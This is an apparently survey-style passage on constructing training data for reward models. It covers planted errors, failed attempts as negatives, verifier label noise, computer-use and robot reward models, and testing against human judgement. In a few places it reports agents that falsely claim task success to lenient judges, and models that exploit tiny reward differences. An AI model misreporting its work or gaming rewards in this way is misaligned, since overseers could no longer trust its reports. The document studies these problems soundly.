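The model in these experiments is a judge that reads an instruction and two answers, writes out its reasoning, and ends with a verdict rather than a score. Wang and colleagues knew which answer should win, so they could check the verdicts automatically. For each pair they sampled 15 judgements, discarded those with the wrong verdict and kept one of the rest at random. If all 15 were wrong, they dropped the pair. They then trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open language model, to reproduce the judgements they had kept. The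 improved judge wrote the judgements for the next round, but each round of training started from the original Llama.

This filter checks only the verdict, not the reasoning. If a judge agrees with the label only one time in five, the chance that at least one of 15 judgements passes is $1 - 0.8^{15}$, or 96%. A mislabelled pair will therefore usually pass the filter, along with a judgement that argues for the wrong output.

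The table shows accuracy on RewardBench. For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of judge on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human annotations.

| Judge | Overall | Ordinary chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B before training | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Constructed pairs, round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Constructed pairs, round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
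| HelpSteer2, round 1 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |

A majority vote over 32 judgements raised the best result to 88.7%, a strong score in 2024. GPT-4 scored 84.3%, and an ordinary reward model that Nvidia had trained on HelpSteer2 from the same Llama model scored 88.8%.

Although the training instructions all involved reasoning, accuracy rose by only 2.5 points on reasoning, compared with 25 points on harder chat. One likely cause of the larger gain is that many of RewardBench's harder chat items pair a good answer with an answer to a similar but different instruction, as the training data does. On MT-Bench, agreement with human judgements of chatbot answers rose only from 77.8% to 78.9% over five rounds.

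Wang and colleagues also mixed their constructed pairs with HelpSteer2 in five different proportions. A single round of training gave 83.5% with constructed pairs alone and 85.6% with human labels alone. The mixtures scored between 83.3% and 85.8%, with no clear pattern, and the two best had constructed-to-human ratios of 1:2 and 5:1. In this experiment, constructed pairs could replace human labels with a loss of about two points, but adding them to human labels raised the score by at most 0.2 points.

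### Fixing the label before writing the answer

*RMBoost* found more benefit from mixing. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, set out to remove the noise that comes from asking a judge model to label two finished answers. Suppose 95% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the judge reports the opposite of the human choice 20% of the time. The label "B is better" then turns up in 23% of cases instead of 5%. Compared with clean data, training gives that label

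$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05} = 4.6$$

times the weight it should have.

RMBoost samples one answer and decides whether the second will be "more preferred" or "less preferred" before generating it. The model then receives the first answer, this label and a list of qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and completeness, and writes a second answer that is better or worse on those qualities. RLCD, an older method, also labels pairs without a judge. It generates the two answers from opposite prompts, but these prompts usually concern a single quality.

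The drawback is that the model would not ordinarily write the second answer. Shen and colleagues argue that this is worth accepting if the change is small compared with the labelling errors it removes. However, their derivation cancels out the probability that people would agree with the chosen label, which amounts to assuming that the model follows its instructions. An optional check by a judge can catch some failures, but leaving it out lowered accuracy by about a point at most.

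The table gives the accuracy of a small reward model, built on Gemini-Nano-1, at predicting human preferences on two tasks.

| Training pairs | Question answering | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 63.7 | 74.6 |
| RMBoost | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| Human labels and judge-labelled pairs | 61.3 | 73.8 |
| Human labels and RLCD | 64.1 | 76.6 |
| Human labels and RMBoost | 68.0 | 77.3 |

Used alone, RMBoost's pairs gave worse results than human labels, but adding them to the human labels improved results. Adding judge-labelled pairs instead made the human data less useful. For question answering, RMBoost's gain depended on its list of qualities. When Shen and colleagues replaced the list with general words such as "good" and "bad", accuracy fell from 68.0% to 63.7%, the same as with human labels alone.

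### Wrong clicks made by rule

Errors are easier to insert in the actions of a computer-use agent, an AI system that operates a computer through its screen. A click is a short command with no prose style, so a program can change a correct click into a wrong one. In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a critic. The critic takes the task, the history, the current screenshot and the agent's proposed action as input, and outputs yes or no before the agent acts.

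Recordings of completed tasks supplied the correct actions, and a program made incorrect versions using rules that copied common failures of real agents. To imitate agents missing small changes on the screen, the program put typing before the click that selects a text box, or repeated a click that had already worked. To imitate agents stopping at the wrong time, it cut a recording short and added the command to finish, or added needless steps after the task was complete. To imitate agents clicking the wrong thing, it moved the click to another element on the same screen.

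Agents also fail to back out of unexpected screens. To cover this failure, the program inserts a screen from a similar recording and counts every action except "back" as wrong. This rule must mislabel some actions, since closing a pop-up window can also be a sensible way to recover.

Wu and colleagues compared these negatives with the more usual kind, actions that GPT-4o had judged wrong. Each training set had 50,000 negatives and 50,000 positives. They tested the critics on 738 model-proposed actions that human experts had labelled. F1 combines the share of correct actions that the critic approves with the share of its approvals that are correct.

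| Training data for the critic | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-VL-7B as released) | 58.27 | 66.23 |
| Negatives labelled by GPT-4o | 55.42 | 67.33 |
| Negatives made by rule | 60.03 | 69.37 |

Training on the GPT-4o labels lowered the critic's accuracy below that of the untrained model, although F1 rose slightly. These changes imply that the critic became too lenient. Its correct approvals rose by about 5% of the test set, and its wrong approvals by about 8%. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on only 62.2% of this test, so many of the actions it labeled as negatives were probably acceptable.

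The critic trained on rule-made negatives beat the one trained on GPT-4o negatives by 34 actions out of 738, which is a fairly convincing margin. It beat the untrained model by only 13 actions, which could be chance. Training on the full data set of about 310,000 examples, followed by reinforcement learning, raised the critic's score to 68.0%, close to GPT-5's 68.2%.

### Reward models that learned to spot the editing

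Planted errors have worked much worse in reward models for questions about images. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues, 2024) describes POVID, a dataset of 17,000 pairs. The positives are answers from an existing training set. For the negatives, GPT-4V rewrote each answer to include a mistake, such as a wrong colour or a false relation between two objects.

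Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, trained a reward model on POVID with the Bradley-Terry loss. It ranked 100.0% of held-out POVID pairs correctly, but as few as 47.8% of the pairs from another dataset, which is slightly worse than guessing. A version trained and tested without the images still ranked 99.5% of POVID pairs correctly, so it must have relied on cues in the text rather than on whether the text matched the image.

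Length explains little of the text-only model's accuracy, which stayed high after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of positives and negatives. In individual pairs, they noticed that GPT-4V's mistakes often came with descriptions irrelevant to the question. The reward model had learned to give such descriptions lower scores instead of checking them against the image. When they slightly changed the two answers in one example, the model no longer scored the correct one higher.

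Unedited data also had shortcuts, so POVID is an extreme case of a common problem. A reward model trained on VLFeedback, in which GPT-4V ranked answers from 12 models, scored 87.1% on held-out VLFeedback pairs with the images and 85.4% without them.

Li and colleagues used the reward model trained on POVID to pick the best of 64 answers from an open vision-language model. This raised the score on a test of faithfulness to the image from 3.26 to 3.43 but lowered the score on a test of general helpfulness from 73.3 to 69.6. The reward model trained on VLFeedback raised both scores, to 3.70 and 80.5.

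Amirloo and colleagues had more success with planted errors, but they trained the policy directly on the pairs, without a reward model. POVID raised accuracy on POPE, a test of whether a model reports objects that aren't there, from 86.4% to 88.1%. They also planted errors in 5,000 highly ranked answers from VLFeedback. Training on these gave 87.5%, compared with 81.8% for all 80,000 original pairs. Direct training may be less affected by traces of the planting, because it only pushes the policy away from text like the negatives, while a reward model has to rank whatever the policy produces.

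*Painting with Words* (2025) describes an alternative to editing image captions, which is to train a captioning model with one preference score that penalises false statements (precision) and another that rewards coverage (recall). In its published examples, the trained model's captions contain fewer false statements and richer descriptions than the starting model's, though examples are weaker evidence than a test.

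### Why planted errors work in some cases

The main difference between these experiments is whether the positives and negatives went through the same process. In POVID the positives came from an old dataset and the negatives from GPT-4V's rewriting, so any habit of GPT-4V's distinguishes the two. In OS-Oracle the positives and negatives are both commands in the same format. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* Mixtral wrote both answers, but it saw the positive when it wrote the negative, which could leave a fainter trace of the process. In RMBoost the rewritten answer is sometimes the better one. If the builder makes it the better one half the time, knowing that an answer is a rewrite doesn't help predict its label.

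One RMBoost result seems to go against this. Shen and colleagues tried a version that always used a reference answer from the dataset as the positive and a worsened copy as the negative, much as in POVID. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.3% on summaries and from 68.0% to 68.8% on question answering. But they also trained this reward model on human-labelled pairs, in which signs of rewriting don't predict the label. Such data probably keeps a reward model from relying on those signs.

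It also matters whether the errors resemble those the policy makes. Wu and colleagues started from the failures of real agents. Amirloo and colleagues got errors from the policy itself. They cut each sentence of a good answer at a random point and had the policy finish it with about 99% of the image hidden, then returned to the original text for the next sentence. If the result meant nearly the same as the original, the program tried again.

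After training on 5,000 of these pairs, the policy scored 88.8% on POPE and its helpfulness rose from 80.9 to 86.3, while training on the full POVID set lowered helpfulness to 78.6. But on a separate test of faithfulness to the image, the policy trained on these pairs scored 2.71, below both the one trained on POVID (3.07) and the untrained model (2.75). When Amirloo and colleagues added noise to the image instead of hiding it, the policy's answers tended to mention that the image was blurry, an obvious trace of the noise.

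### Removing the traces

Suppose a textbook solution to the pencil question reads "7 packs of 12 is 84, and 84 − 15 = 69, so Maya has 69 left." A language model asked to insert an error might return "Maya buys 7 packs of 12 pencils, which is 74 in total. After giving away 15, she has 59 pencils left." This rewrite adds the error but also changes the style. If "in total" appears in 30% of the rewritten negatives and 5% of the textbook positives, then under binary cross-entropy the phrase alone lowers an answer's score by $\ln 6$, or 1.79 points.

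A safer procedure is to ask the model only for the edit, here "change 84 to 74". A program applies it, carries the error through to 59, and checks that the final answer is no longer 69. The check also rejects harmless edits such as "84 − 10 − 5 = 69". The two solutions then differ only in their numbers, but with such pairs the Bradley-Terry score no longer estimates a density ratio.

If the builder wants more varied wording, both solutions should go through the same rewriting prompt. The model rewrites one solution at a time, with instructions to keep every number, and gets no hint about which is faulty. The phrase "in total" should then be about equally common in correct and faulty solutions and do no harm. Lee and colleagues took a similar precaution with their robot instructions. The program has to check the numbers again after the rewriting, because the model may correct 74 back to 84.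 If either copy fails the check, the builder discards both.

Some positives should also get harmless edits, so that an unusual step isn't a sign of a bad answer. In the pencil solution, "84 − 15" can become "84 − 10 − 5". In an answer about an image, the builder can add a true but irrelevant detail, since irrelevant details revealed which of POVID's answers were negatives.

The builder can then test for leftover traces by removing whatever a reader would need to find the error. Li and colleagues removed the images. For the pencil pairs, the builder can replace every number with a blank and train a small classifier to tell positives from negatives. Its accuracy should be little better than 50%. If it reaches 80%, a trace remains, and the builder can look for it in the pairs the classifier separates most confidently. This test checks the data before a reward model is trained, whereas adding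 a meaningless prefix to answers tests the finished model.

When a trace can't be removed, the builder can give less weight to the pairs it affects. Li and colleagues trained a text-only reward model alongside the full one and multiplied each pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{\ell_{\text{text}}}{\ell_{\text{full}} + \ell_{\text{text}}},$$

where $\ell_{\text{text}}$ and $\ell_{\text{full}}$ are the two models' losses on that pair. If the text-only model ranks a pair easily, with a loss of 0.02 against 0.18 for the full model, the pair gets a weight of 0.1. If the text-only model gets the pair wrong, with a loss of 1.8 against 0.6, the weight is 0.75.

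Across three datasets, reweighting raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on familiar data only from 91.4% to 90.2%. It helps less when almost every pair has the trace, because few pairs are left to learn from. With POVID, reweighting raised the helpfulness of the best-of-64 answers from 69.6 to 73.8, barely above the 73.3 that the model scored without a reward model.

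## Collecting negatives from failed attempts

When a program can check the outputs, builders can collect negatives by having the policy attempt each task many times and keeping the attempts that fail. These are the policy's actual mistakes, whereas a planted error resembles them only as far as its builder can guess them. The successes and failures also come from the same model, so they share its habits of wording and layout, and the reward model can't easily use those habits to tell them apart.

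### The verifiers of 2021

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI established the approach that later work followed in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K and sampled 100 solutions to each. A program labelled each solution correct or incorrect by comparing only its final answer with the key. A second copy of GPT-3, the verifier, then learned from these roughly 750,000 solutions to predict whether a solution was correct. The loss was squared error, and replacing it with cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

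The verifier is useful because the program needs an answer key, which new questions don't have. At test time, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier picked one. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one.

Accuracy improved with up to 400 candidates and then fell, because a larger sample is more likely to include an incorrect solution that the verifier scores highly. The verifier did not help when the training set was small, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to overfitting to the correct answers. For example, every correct solution to the pencil question ends in 69, so a verifier that memorises that number can label all 100 samples. Having the verifier predict correctness after every token, instead of only at the end, reduced the overfitting.

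*V-STaR* (2024) builds on the same method of sampling outputs, checking them and picking the best. Later work has mostly focused on getting more accurate labels, incorrect outputs that are harder to detect, or a label for each step, and on extending the method to tasks without an answer key.

### One question, 100 attempts

Suppose the policy writes 100 solutions to the pencil question and 30 of them reach the right answer. Four of the 30 use faulty reasoning, for example "7 packs of 12 is 74, and 74 − 5 = 69", where two mistakes cancel out. Three others are sound but give the answer as "5 packs and 9 pencils", which the program rejects because it accepts only 69.

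| Solutions | Number | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Sound working, answer written as 69 | 23 | Positive |
| Faulty working, answer written as 69 | 4 | Positive |
| Sound working, answer written as 5 packs and 9 pencils | 3 | Negative |
| Wrong answer | 70 | Negative |

The four lucky solutions make the reward model penalize bad working less. If the slip "7 × 12 = 74" also appears in 12 of the wrong solutions, it occurs in 4 positives and 12 negatives, and binary cross-entropy gives a solution a score of $\ln(4/12) = -1.10$ based on the slip alone. Without the lucky solutions, the slip would occur only in negatives and the score would have no lower limit. The lucky solutions would have been the most instructive negatives, because they end in the correct answer, 69, and only the working shows that they are bad.

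The three rejected solutions, by contrast, train the reward model to penalise answers in mixed units, just as an answer key that rejects "sixty-nine" trains it to penalise answers spelled out in words.

Together the two errors can make a reward model rank lucky solutions above sound ones. Suppose the model can tell sound, lucky and wrong solutions apart but ignores how the answer is written. Twenty-three of the 26 sound solutions are positives, so their ideal score is $\ln(23/3) = 2.04$. All four lucky solutions are positives, so their ideal score has no upper limit.

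Pairing every positive with every negative reduces the effect of labeling errors. In 1,890 of the $27 \times 73 = 1{,}971$ pairs, the rejected solution has a wrong answer. Both solutions are sound in another 69, and a lucky solution is preferred to a sound one in only 12.

### How often the labels are wrong

Lucky solutions are common. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports a test on 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model, in which Claude judged that 26% of the solutions with correct answers had flawed reasoning. The paper proposes dropping the half of the correct-answer solutions that a step-scoring model rates lowest. This removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with about 50% if half were dropped at random, and about 18% of the remaining solutions would still be flawed.

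*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) classifies the flaws in solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Some contain an error that doesn't affect the final answer, such as finding $x = -5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $|x|$. Some apply a rule without checking that it holds, some depend on a numerical coincidence, and some state the right expression without deriving it. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found such solutions across different models, datasets and sampling methods.

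Wrongly rejected answers are also common. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had two language models review 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected. Both models judged 38.5% of the answers correct, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by formatting and notation.

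Other papers report lower figures, partly because they use a different denominator. In the pencil example, the three wrongly rejected solutions are 4% of everything the program rejected but 10% of the right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) uses the second measure and reports that rule-based checkers reject 14% of correct responses on average.

Replacing the rules with a judge model shifts the errors from wrong rejections to mostly wrong acceptances. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared the two on 500 maths answers. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52, including 0.028672 where the answer key had the equivalent fraction 448/15625, and wrongly accepted none. The judge model wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168.

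A sensible compromise is to keep the rules and send only the answers they reject to a second checker. Xu and colleagues trained a small language model to do this, and using it in reinforcement learning raised pass rates on maths benchmarks by up to 10%. When collecting training data, an easier option is to discard any answer on which the two checkers disagree.

### Training a model to fail convincingly

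Many failed attempts are easy negatives because their reasoning is obviously flawed. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to produce better negatives, which they call plausible negative samples. In their opening example, a reward model scores an ordinary failure at −3.13, a correct solution at 3.21 and a plausible wrong solution at 3.34.

They first trained that reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, using the Bradley-Terry loss and a penalty that keeps the two scores in a pair centred on zero. They then trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, by reinforcement learning with the usual reward turned around:

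$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.5\,r_{\text{rm}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{cot}} & \text{if the answer is wrong,} \\ 0.5\,r_{\text{cot}} & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ -1 & \text{if the format is broken.} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_{\text{rm}}$ is the reward model's score and $r_{\text{cot}}$ is a judge model's rating of the reasoning, both scaled to between 0 and 1. A wrong answer therefore gets a reward between 1 and 2, and a right one gets at most 0.5.

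The format rule keeps a model from failing every question by leaving out the final answer. Di and colleagues also rounded the reward model's scores to a few fixed levels. They found that without the rounding, the negatives were about as useful as those made with no reward model, and they suspect that the model was exploiting tiny differences in score. Another loophole seems to remain, because a correct answer in a form that the checker can't read, such as "5 packs and 9 pencils", also counts as wrong and would earn the higher reward. A second checker should therefore go over the finished negatives.

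Di and colleagues used the plausible wrong solutions as the rejected side of training pairs and the target model's own correct solutions as the preferred side. They used these pairs for direct preference optimisation on models already trained with reinforcement learning, so the results concern the policy and not a reward model. The table gives the average score on seven maths and science tests, corrected because the published averages divide the sum of the seven scores by eight.

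| Model | Reinforcement learning alone | Then pairs with ordinary wrong answers | Then pairs with plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Training on plausible negatives beat training on ordinary wrong answers by 1.2, 5.0 and 0.9 points on the three models. But ordinary wrong answers made all three models worse, so plausible negatives gained only 0.3 to 0.6 points over no further training. The 2.03% improvement in the paper's abstract matches the gap to a different baseline, a model that had learned to copy wrong solutions.

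For Qwen2.5-7B, the small gain comes entirely from ARC, a set of school science questions, where the score rose from 85.7 to 90.4. The average on the other six tests fell slightly.

One reason may be that these are no longer the policy's own mistakes. An automatic annotator found mostly logical errors in the ordinary failures and mostly errors of knowledge, such as a misstated theorem, in the plausible ones. The same 7-billion-parameter model also wrote the negatives for all three policies. Errors that the reward model can't detect are useful negatives, but a policy that rarely makes them gains less from learning to avoid them.

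### Wrong answers as a measure of each step

A failed solution usually contains some correct steps. It might correctly find that there are 84 pencils and then write "84 − 15 = 79", but a single negative label covers both steps. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) trained policies directly on pairs of right and wrong solutions and found that performance largely stopped improving as they added problems. When they instead found the step after which the model usually fails and built the pair around it, performance improved by as much as they would have expected from eight times as much correct data.

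Scoring every step normally takes a lot of sampling. The usual method, called Monte Carlo estimation, has the model finish the solution several times from each step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, replace the sampling with the model's own probabilities. For a question $q$ with correct answer $A$, the score of step $s_i$ is

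$$r_i = \log\frac{p(A \mid q, s_i)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde A_m \mid q, s_i)}{p(\tilde A_m \mid q)},$$

where $\tilde A_1, \dots, \tilde A_M$ are wrong answers. A step scores high if it makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

Suppose the model gives 69 a probability of 0.2 before any working and gives each of four wrong answers 0.05. The step "7 × 12 = 84" raises 69 to 0.6 and halves the probability of each wrong answer, so it scores $\ln 3 + \ln 2 = 1.79$. The step "7 × 12 = 74" lowers 69 to 0.05 and raises 59, one of the wrong answers, to 0.5. If the other three don't change, it scores $-\ln 4 - \tfrac14\ln 10 = -1.96$. The incorrect step gets a low score even if the solution later reaches 69 by luck, whereas a label based on the final answer would not penalize it.

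The model itself generates the wrong answers, four for each question. If it keeps answering an easy question correctly, the procedure creates a wrong answer by changing an operator or flipping a sign. For the pencil question, adding the 15 instead of subtracting it gives 99. A sigmoid then turns the scores into labels between 0 and 1, and a reward model is trained on these labels with binary cross-entropy.

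The reward model needed the wrong answers to rank steps well. Lee, Hong and Lee measured how well it ranked good steps above bad ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.419, worse than chance, when trained with only the first term of the formula, and 0.765 with both terms. A likely explanation is that some steps, such as "so the number of pencils left is", make every answer more probable, and the first term gives them a high score for that.

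Having at least one wrong answer mattered much more than how many there were. Using one, two or four gave results within a few points of each other, and using one gave the best accuracy when the reward model picked among solutions to MATH problems. Lee, Hong and Lee suggest that averaging over more answers brings in easier ones and weakens the contrast. They kept four because the scores then depend less on which answers the model produces.

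Labelling took 16% of the time and 2% of the generated text that Monte Carlo estimation needed. Best-of-8 accuracy on MATH was 48.2% with the new labels and 45.4% with the Monte Carlo ones. The method depends on the labelling model interpreting the problem and its steps correctly, because no checker corrects misleading scores. The paper tested the scores only for choosing among samples, not in reinforcement learning.

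### Computer tasks without an answer key

A computer-use agent's task often has no final answer to check. The agent has to leave a spreadsheet sorted or a meeting booked, and somebody has to write a separate checking program for each such task. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) first measured how well judge models could do the checking. People spent about 800 hours labelling 1,019 recordings of agents, and 27 judge models labelled the same recordings. The judges accepted failed runs about three times as often as they rejected successful ones. Their verdicts depended far more on the agent's written account than on the screenshots, so they could accept a failed run if the agent confidently claimed success at the end.

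Small judges can be lenient. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B accepted 98.9% of the successful runs but caught only 59.9% of the failures. On a harder subset, mostly runs on which human annotators had disagreed, it caught 14.1%.

Accepting a failed run does more harm than rejecting a successful one. If an agent completes 20 of 100 tasks, the untrained judge would accept about 20 of the successes and 32 of the 80 failures, so about 62% of the rewarded runs would be failures. Training would then reinforce whatever the agent did in those runs, including announcing that the task was done. Wrongly rejecting a success wastes a good example, which slows learning but doesn't reward the wrong behaviour.

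To train a stricter reward model, the team deliberately collected extra failures, because public data contains few of them and the model has to learn what to reject. Agents built on five families of models attempted the tasks. For the mobile data, one strong and one weak model attempted the same instructions, which produced about 1,000 runs that looked successful but weren't.

Several strong judges then labelled each run. A majority vote would have helped little, because the judges tend to make the same mistakes, and a vote of three beat the best single judge by only about a point. But a training set, unlike a benchmark, can leave out runs, so Sun, Cheng and colleagues kept a run only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented. This left about 85% of the runs. The filter also removed runs that had failed for reasons outside the agent's control, such as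 a website that blocked it.

These labels are the judges' opinions rather than constructed labels, so the filter can't catch a mistake that all the judges make. It also discards the hardest cases, which are the most useful for training a reward model.

Training on nearly 100,000 judgements, followed by reinforcement learning aimed at false successes, changed the 9-billion-parameter judge as follows.

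| | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Failures caught, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 98.9% | 59.9% | 14.1% |
| After training | 86.6% | 86.0% | 57.6% |

With the trained judge, the agent in the example would be rewarded for about 17 successes and 11 failures, so failures would fall from 62% of the rewarded runs to 39%. Part of this change comes from the judge being stricter. On the hard subset, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures rose only from 55.9% to 61.9%, where guessing would score 50%. But the 51,200 judgements in a short training run would cost about $68, compared with about $4,000 for Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate judge in the study.

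### Robot failures made in simulation

Collecting failures from a real robot is slow and can break things. RoboReward avoided this by relabelling and clipping recordings of successes, but those recordings don't show failures such as dropped objects. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) produced failures in a simulator instead.

Their program plans each task in five phases, in which the robot reaches for, grasps, lifts, moves and places the object. It then disrupts one of the phases. Switching off collision avoidance makes the arm hit the object or the table. Shifting the grasp target makes the gripper close on air, and random rotations during the move make the object fall. In other runs, the arm shakes, or the robot has a collision and recovers. Every frame gets a progress score from 0 to 1, which rises until the failure and then falls.

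Sabotage doesn't always cause a failure. A gripper aimed at the wrong spot may pick up the object anyway, and the recording would then be a mislabelled negative. The program therefore checks the state of the simulation and discards any run that didn't fail as intended. For a run meant to show a missed grasp, for example, the program keeps the recording only if the object hardly moved.

Fang and colleagues generated about 12,500 simulated runs, roughly 2,300 of them successes, and added recordings from three existing collections, for a total of nearly 27,000. They trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on these and measured its average error in predicting progress.

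| Reward model | Average error |
|---|---|
| DenseReward | 0.081 |
| DenseReward, trained without failures | 0.131 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.230 |
| Robometer | 0.366 |

The comparison favours DenseReward because the test uses Fang and colleagues' own progress labels, which follow a convention for how fast the score should fall after a collision. The other two models never learned that convention. Training on failures accounts for only about a third of DenseReward's lead over RoboReward, since the version trained without them also beat RoboReward comfortably. On recordings of real robots, DenseReward's error was 0.259, about three times its overall error but still below RoboReward's 0.484.

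They also tried the scores on a real robot arm, adding them to a signal that recorded whether the task was finished. The success rate rose from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. Each rate comes from ten trials, so the gains are two and three extra successes.

The simulator produces only the failures its designers thought of. None of these failures shows the robot completing the task with the wrong object, which was a common cause of RoboReward's false success detections on a real robot. Changing the instruction on a successful recording is an easy way to produce that kind of negative, so simulated accidents are better as an addition to relabelled recordings than as a replacement for them.

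## Testing the reward model against human judgement

Builders often hold back some of their constructed pairs and check whether the reward model ranks them correctly. This shows whether the model has learned the distinction in the pairs, but the held-out pairs come from the same procedure as the training pairs and so have the same faults. The reward model that Li and colleagues trained on POVID ranked every held-out POVID pair correctly but did no better than guessing on another dataset.

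Held-out pairs made by the same procedure contain only the kinds of flaws that the procedure produces. If every negative for the pencil question ends in a wrong number, for example, the test has no pair of correct solutions in which one explains the steps and the other skips them. It therefore can't show whether the reward model would prefer the solution that a pupil can follow.

Public benchmarks only partly solve this. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note that RewardBench's pairs also came from a semi-automatic process. They compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise in RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 didn't consistently bring higher scores on newer benchmarks. Benchmarks can contain shortcuts too. The search in *UNMASK* found that an apologetic refusal perfectly predicted the label in the safety items of RewardBench 2.

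### A test with people

A better test uses the current policy's own answers instead of constructed ones. The builder has the policy answer each of a set of prompts not used in training several times, then pairs two answers to the same prompt. Without seeing the reward model's scores, people pick the better answer or call a tie, and briefly explain why.

The answers should come from the current policy because the reward model's mistakes depend on which answers it scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, concludes that these errors shift as the policy improves, so accuracy before training is a poor guide to robustness during it. The survey also found that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and repeat the error. In half of the pairs, one answer should be the one the reward model scores highest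 out of, say, 16. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both favour such answers, and a random sample may contain very few of them. The builder should report results for the two halves separately.

The results also need splitting by difficulty and by the reasons people gave, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, trained a model to look at two images from robot runs and pick the one closer to success. One version learned only from successful runs, where the later image is better by construction. Its overall accuracy in simulation was 88.6%, against 93.6% for a version that also learned from the policy's own failures. The gap was larger on pairs that set a success against a failure, where the first version's accuracy was 26% lower. When the two images were only a few seconds apart, the accuracy of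 two earlier methods fell from 73% to 56%.

Some disagreements between the reward model and human judges will come from wrong training labels. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) reports that 49% of the code samples that failed machine-written tests passed tests written by junior programmers. A reward model trained on such samples as negatives would learn to give good code low scores. If people often like answers that the reward model scores low, the builder should check the negatives first.

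### What 200 comparisons can settle

Suppose the reward model agrees with people on 140 of 200 comparisons, or 70%. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{200}} = 0.032,$$

and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side, so it runs from 64% to 76%. The model is clearly better than guessing, but its true accuracy could easily be 65% or 75%. The table gives the interval around 70% for other numbers of comparisons.

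| Comparisons | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | 57% to 83% |
| 200 | 64% to 76% |
| 900 | 67% to 73% |

Splitting 200 comparisons into four equal groups leaves 50 in each, which is enough to detect accuracy falling to chance but not a ten-point drop. A builder who cares about one kind of task should collect more comparisons of that kind.

The calculation assumes the comparisons are independent. If they come from 40 prompts with five pairs each, and results within a prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the 200 comparisons provide about as much information as 91 independent ones. The interval then widens to 61–79%, so using many prompts with one pair each is better.

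Comparing two reward models takes less data if both score the same pairs. Suppose a second model agrees with people on 126 of the 200 pairs, or 63%, which is 7 points below the first. If each model were tested on a separate set of 200 pairs, the standard error of the gap would be 4.7 points, so the gap could be chance. When both are tested on the same set, only the pairs that exactly one model gets right affect the gap. If the first model alone gets 30 pairs right and the second alone gets 16, the standard error falls to 3.4 points, and the gap is just over two standard errors.

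People also make mistakes, which lowers the score of even a perfect reward model. If one label in ten is wrong, and these errors are unrelated to the model's errors, a model that agrees with 70% of the labels is right 75% of the time, since $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$. Having two people judge some of the same pairs gives a rough estimate of the labels' error rate.

### Three robot reward models against human rankings

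In *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested robot reward models against human judgement. They argue that these models are too optimistic because their training data contains so few real failures.

The test runs came from RoboArena, the collection of real attempts that also supplied training data for RoboReward. Several robot policies try the same task from similar starting positions, and a person scores each run from 0 to 100. The test used 723 tasks with two to six runs each. A reward model scores a run by summing its rewards over all frames, and its accuracy is the share of pairs of runs that it ranks the same way as the person did, excluding ties.

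One of the three models, ReWiND, uses mismatched and rewound recordings of successes as negatives. Tian and colleagues trained it on Open X-Embodiment with the published code. Another, GVL, prompts a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to rate the shuffled frames of a video. The third, Dopamine, is a vision-language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on automatic progress labels. It also receives a picture of the finished task.

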